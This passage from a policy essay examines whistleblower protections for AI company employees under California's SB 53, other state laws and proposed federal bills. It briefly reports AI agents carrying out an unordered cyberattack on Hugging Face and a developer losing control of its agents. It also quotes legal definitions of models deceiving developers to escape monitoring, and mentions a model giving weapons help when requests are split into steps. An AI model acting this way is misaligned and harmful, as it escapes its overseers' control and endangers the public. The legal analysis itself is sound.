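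Wiblin suggests in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that such letters might work even when they demand nothing specific, because companies fear that their staff will decide they are working for the villains. That would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. This is plausible for Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety. It would also explain why exposure did less at xAI, whose owner showed little worry when safety staff left. But Wiblin is arguing for more of this pressure, and nobody has shown that a company changed a release because it was struggling to recruit.

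### What disclosure can cost

Some details help attackers as much as the public. Jones handled this fairly well in his LinkedIn letter, which said that DALL-E 3 had an unfixed weakness but did not explain how to exploit it. His later examples were safe to publish because they used prompts anyone could think of, such as "car accident". An employee who published prompts that make a model help with a cyberattack would be giving attackers instructions. Technical leaks can also help competitors. When The Information reported that Astra's new design revealed less of the model's reasoning, it alerted outside researchers to a safety problem but also let competitors know that the design worked.

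Leaks also change what colleagues share with each other. In February 2026 The Information reported, citing one unnamed source, that OpenAI's security staff had built a version of ChatGPT that could read the company's Slack messages, emails and documents. They gave it news articles, and it searched for employees who had had access to the leaked information. An engineer who knows this may stop writing her doubts about a test in a shared channel, which would deprive reviewers of evidence they need. Managers may also respond to leaks by showing test results to fewer people, which leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake.

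A company can't always answer an accusation, particularly when the answer involves an employee's conduct. OpenAI gave only a general reason for the three dismissals in October, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Readers who hear details from only one side tend to believe that side, which can be unfair to the company. But a company with something to hide can also say that it can't discuss an employee's conduct.

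Hindsight also distorts these reports. Suppose OpenAI's staff disagree in one year about whether to report 500 alarming user accounts to the police, and leaders decide not to report any of them. If one of those users later commits a murder, the press will report that employees had warned about him, and the decision will look reckless. The press won't cover the other 499 users, many of them harmless people whose private conversations would have been exposed if the company had called the police about them all. One would need to look at all 500 cases to judge the leaders' rule.

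Many of these problems would be smaller if employees could take a concern to someone outside the company who can check the evidence and keep it confidential. In his January 2024 letter, Jones proposed something similar, asking the government to create a system for reporting and tracking AI risks and to assure employees that they could use it without fear of retaliation.

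## Which employees does the law protect?

California now offers the kind of protection Shane Jones asked for, but only to some employees of the companies that train the largest models. The protection depends partly on an employee's duties, so a company can remove it by moving the employee to another team.

### Who counts in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI, in September 2025, and its whistleblower sections took effect the following January. They protect a "covered employee", which the text on FindLaw defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

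- Someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and so shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

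Whether an employee meets the definition depends on their duties, whatever their team is called. A security engineer who guards model weights probably qualifies, although few people would call her a responsible-AI worker. A reviewer who tests a recruiting tool for bias does not, however senior. Most of the ethics staff who spoke to researchers worked on similar problems to that reviewer's.

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* called the definition narrow and unprecedented. The definition is also vague, because it is unclear whether a product engineer who spends one afternoon a month helping with safety tests is "responsible" for the risk.

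SB 53 also protects only people whose employment contract is under California law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, so a Google DeepMind researcher employed in London would have to rely on other laws. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's protections before passing it, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. An outside expert hired to attack a model before launch could therefore report the same fault as an employee and have no protection under SB 53.

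### Which warnings count

SB 53 protects covered employees who disclose information if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's other rules, such as those on reporting safety incidents. FindLaw also publishes the section on disclosures, which sets out these conditions.

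A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
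- escaping the control of its developer or user

Most of the warnings that have reached the press would fail this test. Jones's pictures, Meta's rules for chatbots and OpenAI's adult mode involved none of the three. Someone who had foreseen the cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would have had a better case, because nobody had ordered it. But she would still have needed grounds to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, which an attack on one company might not have seemed likely to cause.

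To be protected, she must also report the problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct it. She can use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR aren't on the law's list of recipients.

### One danger, four people

Suppose a large developer in California is about to release a model, and an evaluator on its biological-risk team finds that the model gives expert help with a dangerous pathogen if the user splits the request into small steps. Suppose also that her managers decide to launch anyway, and that this breaks no law. If she writes to the attorney general about it, SB 53 forbids the company to punish her for doing so.

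Now suppose the company had reorganised a month earlier and moved her to the team that builds its coding assistant, at the same pay but with no testing duties. Out of curiosity, she tries her old prompts on the finished model, and they still work. Her letter to the attorney general is probably unprotected because assessing this risk is no longer her job, even though she has the same expertise and evidence. A letter from a product engineer who notices the fault by accident is probably unprotected too.

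| Who reports the fault | If the danger breaks no law | If the company has also broken SB 53's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator on the biological-risk team | Protection under SB 53 | Protection under SB 53 |
| The same evaluator after moving to a product job | Probably none | Protection under the state's general whistleblower law |
| Product engineer | Probably none | Protection under the state's general whistleblower law |
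| Contractor who tests the model | None under SB 53 | None under SB 53 |

SB 53 leaves the general law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, in place for employees who aren't covered. The Institute for Law & AI describes two tiers of protection as a result. All employees are protected when they report a breach of SB 53, but only covered employees are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law.

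A change of manager alone shouldn't affect whether the law protects an employee. If the evaluator had moved to the product team and kept testing for biological risks, she would presumably still be responsible for those risks. Likewise, of the 90 or so people Google moved from DeepMind to global affairs in September 2026, those who still test models for weapons risks and work under California law should have kept their protected status. Staff who move to ordinary product work probably lose it.

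The evaluator is in a stronger position if she reports the fault before the reorganisation. The company can't lawfully punish her for that report, and moving her could itself be a punishment. She would have trouble proving that it was if 30 other people moved on the same day. The definition also doesn't make clear whether the law still protects her if she reports while covered and the company dismisses her after the move, so a court might have to decide.

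A reorganisation also changes whom she can safely tell. Suppose she stays on the biological-risk team but her boss, the person she trusts most, moves to product work. He no longer has authority over her or the power to order an investigation. If she confides in him, she may have no protection, even though she is still a covered employee.

The total number of safety staff doesn't show how many employees the law fully protects. For example, a developer might have 40 safety staff, of whom 25 test for catastrophic risks and 15 work on bias and offensive content. If it moves ten of the testers to product jobs and hires ten more people to work on content, it still has 40 safety staff and has dismissed nobody, but the number with SB 53's full protection falls from 25 to 15.

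Employees may be able to find out whether their company regards them as covered. A developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by keeping a notice on display at its workplaces or by sending each of them a written notice every year, which they must acknowledge. A company that chooses the annual notice has to decide who gets it, so someone who stops receiving it after a reorganisation may infer that the company no longer regards them as covered. Sending the notice to all staff would be better evidence than displaying it that the company regards them all as covered.

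### The anonymous channel

The largest developers must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. This standard is a little easier to meet because the employee only has to believe in good faith that the danger or breach exists. The company must update her every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses.

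The quarterly rule could be the most useful part of SB 53 at a company that has closed its safety team, because it requires warnings to reach the directors even when there is no head of safety to pass them on. But companies must follow it only for reports from covered employees, and closing the team may leave fewer covered employees.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI's rules met the law's core requirements but did not promise monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may provide both anyway. AIWI also took the fact that anyone at OpenAI can use the anonymous channel as a sign that the company counts all its employees as covered. That reading is generous, because opening the channel to everyone doesn't oblige OpenAI to accept in court that everyone had legal protection.

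### Proving retaliation

Employers seldom admit to retaliation, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. Under SB 53, an employee first has to show that her report was probably at least part of the reason for her dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much stricter standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 were probably covered employees, but it is less clear whether the law protects them. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that all three worked on safety or alignment teams and that two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said he had taken his worries about monitoring models to a senior executive, who may well count as someone with authority over him. He would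 also have to show that he had reasonable cause to believe that models that reveal less of their reasoning pose a catastrophic risk.

Tomek Korbak's position looks weaker if OpenAI dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, because METR is not on the law's list of recipients. He would have to argue that his warnings inside the company contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then need strong proof that it would have dismissed him anyway for mishandling sensitive information. In the statement that Financial Express reproduced, OpenAI's research leaders promised to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, so a judge might ask why they did not forgive his.

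None of the three is known to have sued under SB 53. The other dismissal to reach court, that of former xAI engineer Devin Kim, happened in September 2025, before the whistleblower sections took effect. So nobody yet knows how broadly judges will read "responsible for".

An employee who sues can ask for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must consider how the company's conduct affects other covered employees' willingness to speak, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers. Tech Policy Press nevertheless objected that the law lacks proper remedies and a time limit for bringing a claim.

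California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on these sections. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents in which it lost control of its agents. OpenAI told reporters that it had dealt constructively with the attorney general's office, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A covered employee who had reasonable cause to think those incidents posed a catastrophic risk could lawfully give the attorney general the details he says he lacks.

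### Dangers that break no law

Outside California, the law usually protects an AI employee only if what she reports is illegal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Dodd-Frank Act protect people who report financial wrongdoing. The evaluator who found the pathogen fault could use them if, for example, her company had told investors that the model passed every safety test, but if it had told them nothing, she would have no fraud to report.

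AIWI warns that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation also doesn't protect people who report only inside the company and never tell the Securities and Exchange Commission, as the Supreme Court decided in a case involving Digital Realty. Many people raise a concern with their manager first because it seems the loyal thing to do. AIWI cites research which found that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't show that going straight to a regulator is safer. If about 90% of whistleblowers start inside the company, the figure would be that high even if internal reports were no riskier than others.

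Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law already protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger that breaks no law, but only if they are government employees. A government scientist who found the pathogen fault while testing the model would be protected for reporting it, but the company's evaluator would not be, even with the same test results.

Most states protect only reports of legal violations, but New York is an exception. An evaluator there may therefore be protected under the state's general whistleblower law, regardless of what its law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, adds for employees. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, but an evaluator there would also have to check the state's general whistleblower law.

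In Europe, the main protection is the Whistleblower Directive, which covers people who learn through their work that someone has broken EU law in certain fields. OpenAI is subject to it, and AIWI noted that the company's promise to ask for consent before sharing a reporter's identity appears only in the section of its reporting rules for EU staff. The EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models, also runs an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Both the Directive and the tool are limited to breaches of law, so an employee worried about a danger that no rule covers is in much the same position as the product engineer in California.

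### The federal whistleblower bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would remove most of these distinctions. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees of AI companies who report a breach of federal law, a security weakness that could let foreigners steal AI technology, or a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) also lists independent contractors among those protected, although according to Sayidali and colleagues, a later version of the text added them.

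Under this bill, the evaluator would stay protected after moving to the coding team, and the product engineer would be protected from the start. To qualify, neither would need to expect 50 casualties. Sayidali and colleagues say that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe for a danger to count as "substantial and specific".

According to AIWI, the bill would also stop companies from using confidentiality agreements to silence such reports or forcing disputes over them into private arbitration, and it would provide double back pay. The confidentiality limit would cover exit agreements like those OpenAI used until May 2024.

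A broad standard has costs for employers. An engineer dismissed for poor work might sue because he had once complained about a test, and the prospect of double back pay would encourage him to do so. The requirement that he reasonably believed there was a danger should defeat the weakest claims, but probably only after the company had paid legal fees. Sayidali and colleagues, who include AIWI's founder, give more attention to gaps in the bill than to these costs.

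In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. His bill was still pending on 5 November. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so unless the defence bill includes the protections, supporters will have to start again.

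### A national law could override California's

Another federal proposal could weaken California's protections. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that it would put the rules in California's, New York's and Illinois's advanced AI laws under federal control. The representatives then split the draft into separate bills, and the safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act.

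The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That list doesn't include employee protection, so SB 53's whistleblower sections might survive. But if the federal act displaced California's rules on transparency and incidents, those sections would protect less, because nobody could report a company for breaking the displaced rules. The product engineer, who is protected only when reporting a breach, would lose the most. The Great American AI Act included its own whistleblower protections, which might make up for this.

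Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill with a similar effect, according to Wiblin, who criticised it strongly. The bill would have stopped states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. Anthropic has since said it will rewrite the part on state laws.

Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on a December debate in Washington. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, wanted one national standard because state rules can conflict and complying with all of them costs small companies the most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, answered that states had acted because Congress had not, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Alan Butler of EPIC thought a national law could provide consistency if it matched the strongest state protections.

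Schruers's argument is strong where state laws contradict each other, as in his example of rules that require websites to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they may keep to do it. It is much weaker for whistleblowing, because a company that never punishes anyone for reporting a danger obeys every state's law.

Fiefia's own bill shows how hard it can be for a state to act. It would have given whistleblowers a right to sue, and it passed a Utah House committee without opposition. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to try again.

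*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which improves her chances. Under her version, someone would still have to decide which law is weaker. If Congress protected every employee but made retaliation harder to prove than California does, the product engineer would be better off under the federal law, while the evaluator might be better off under SB 53.
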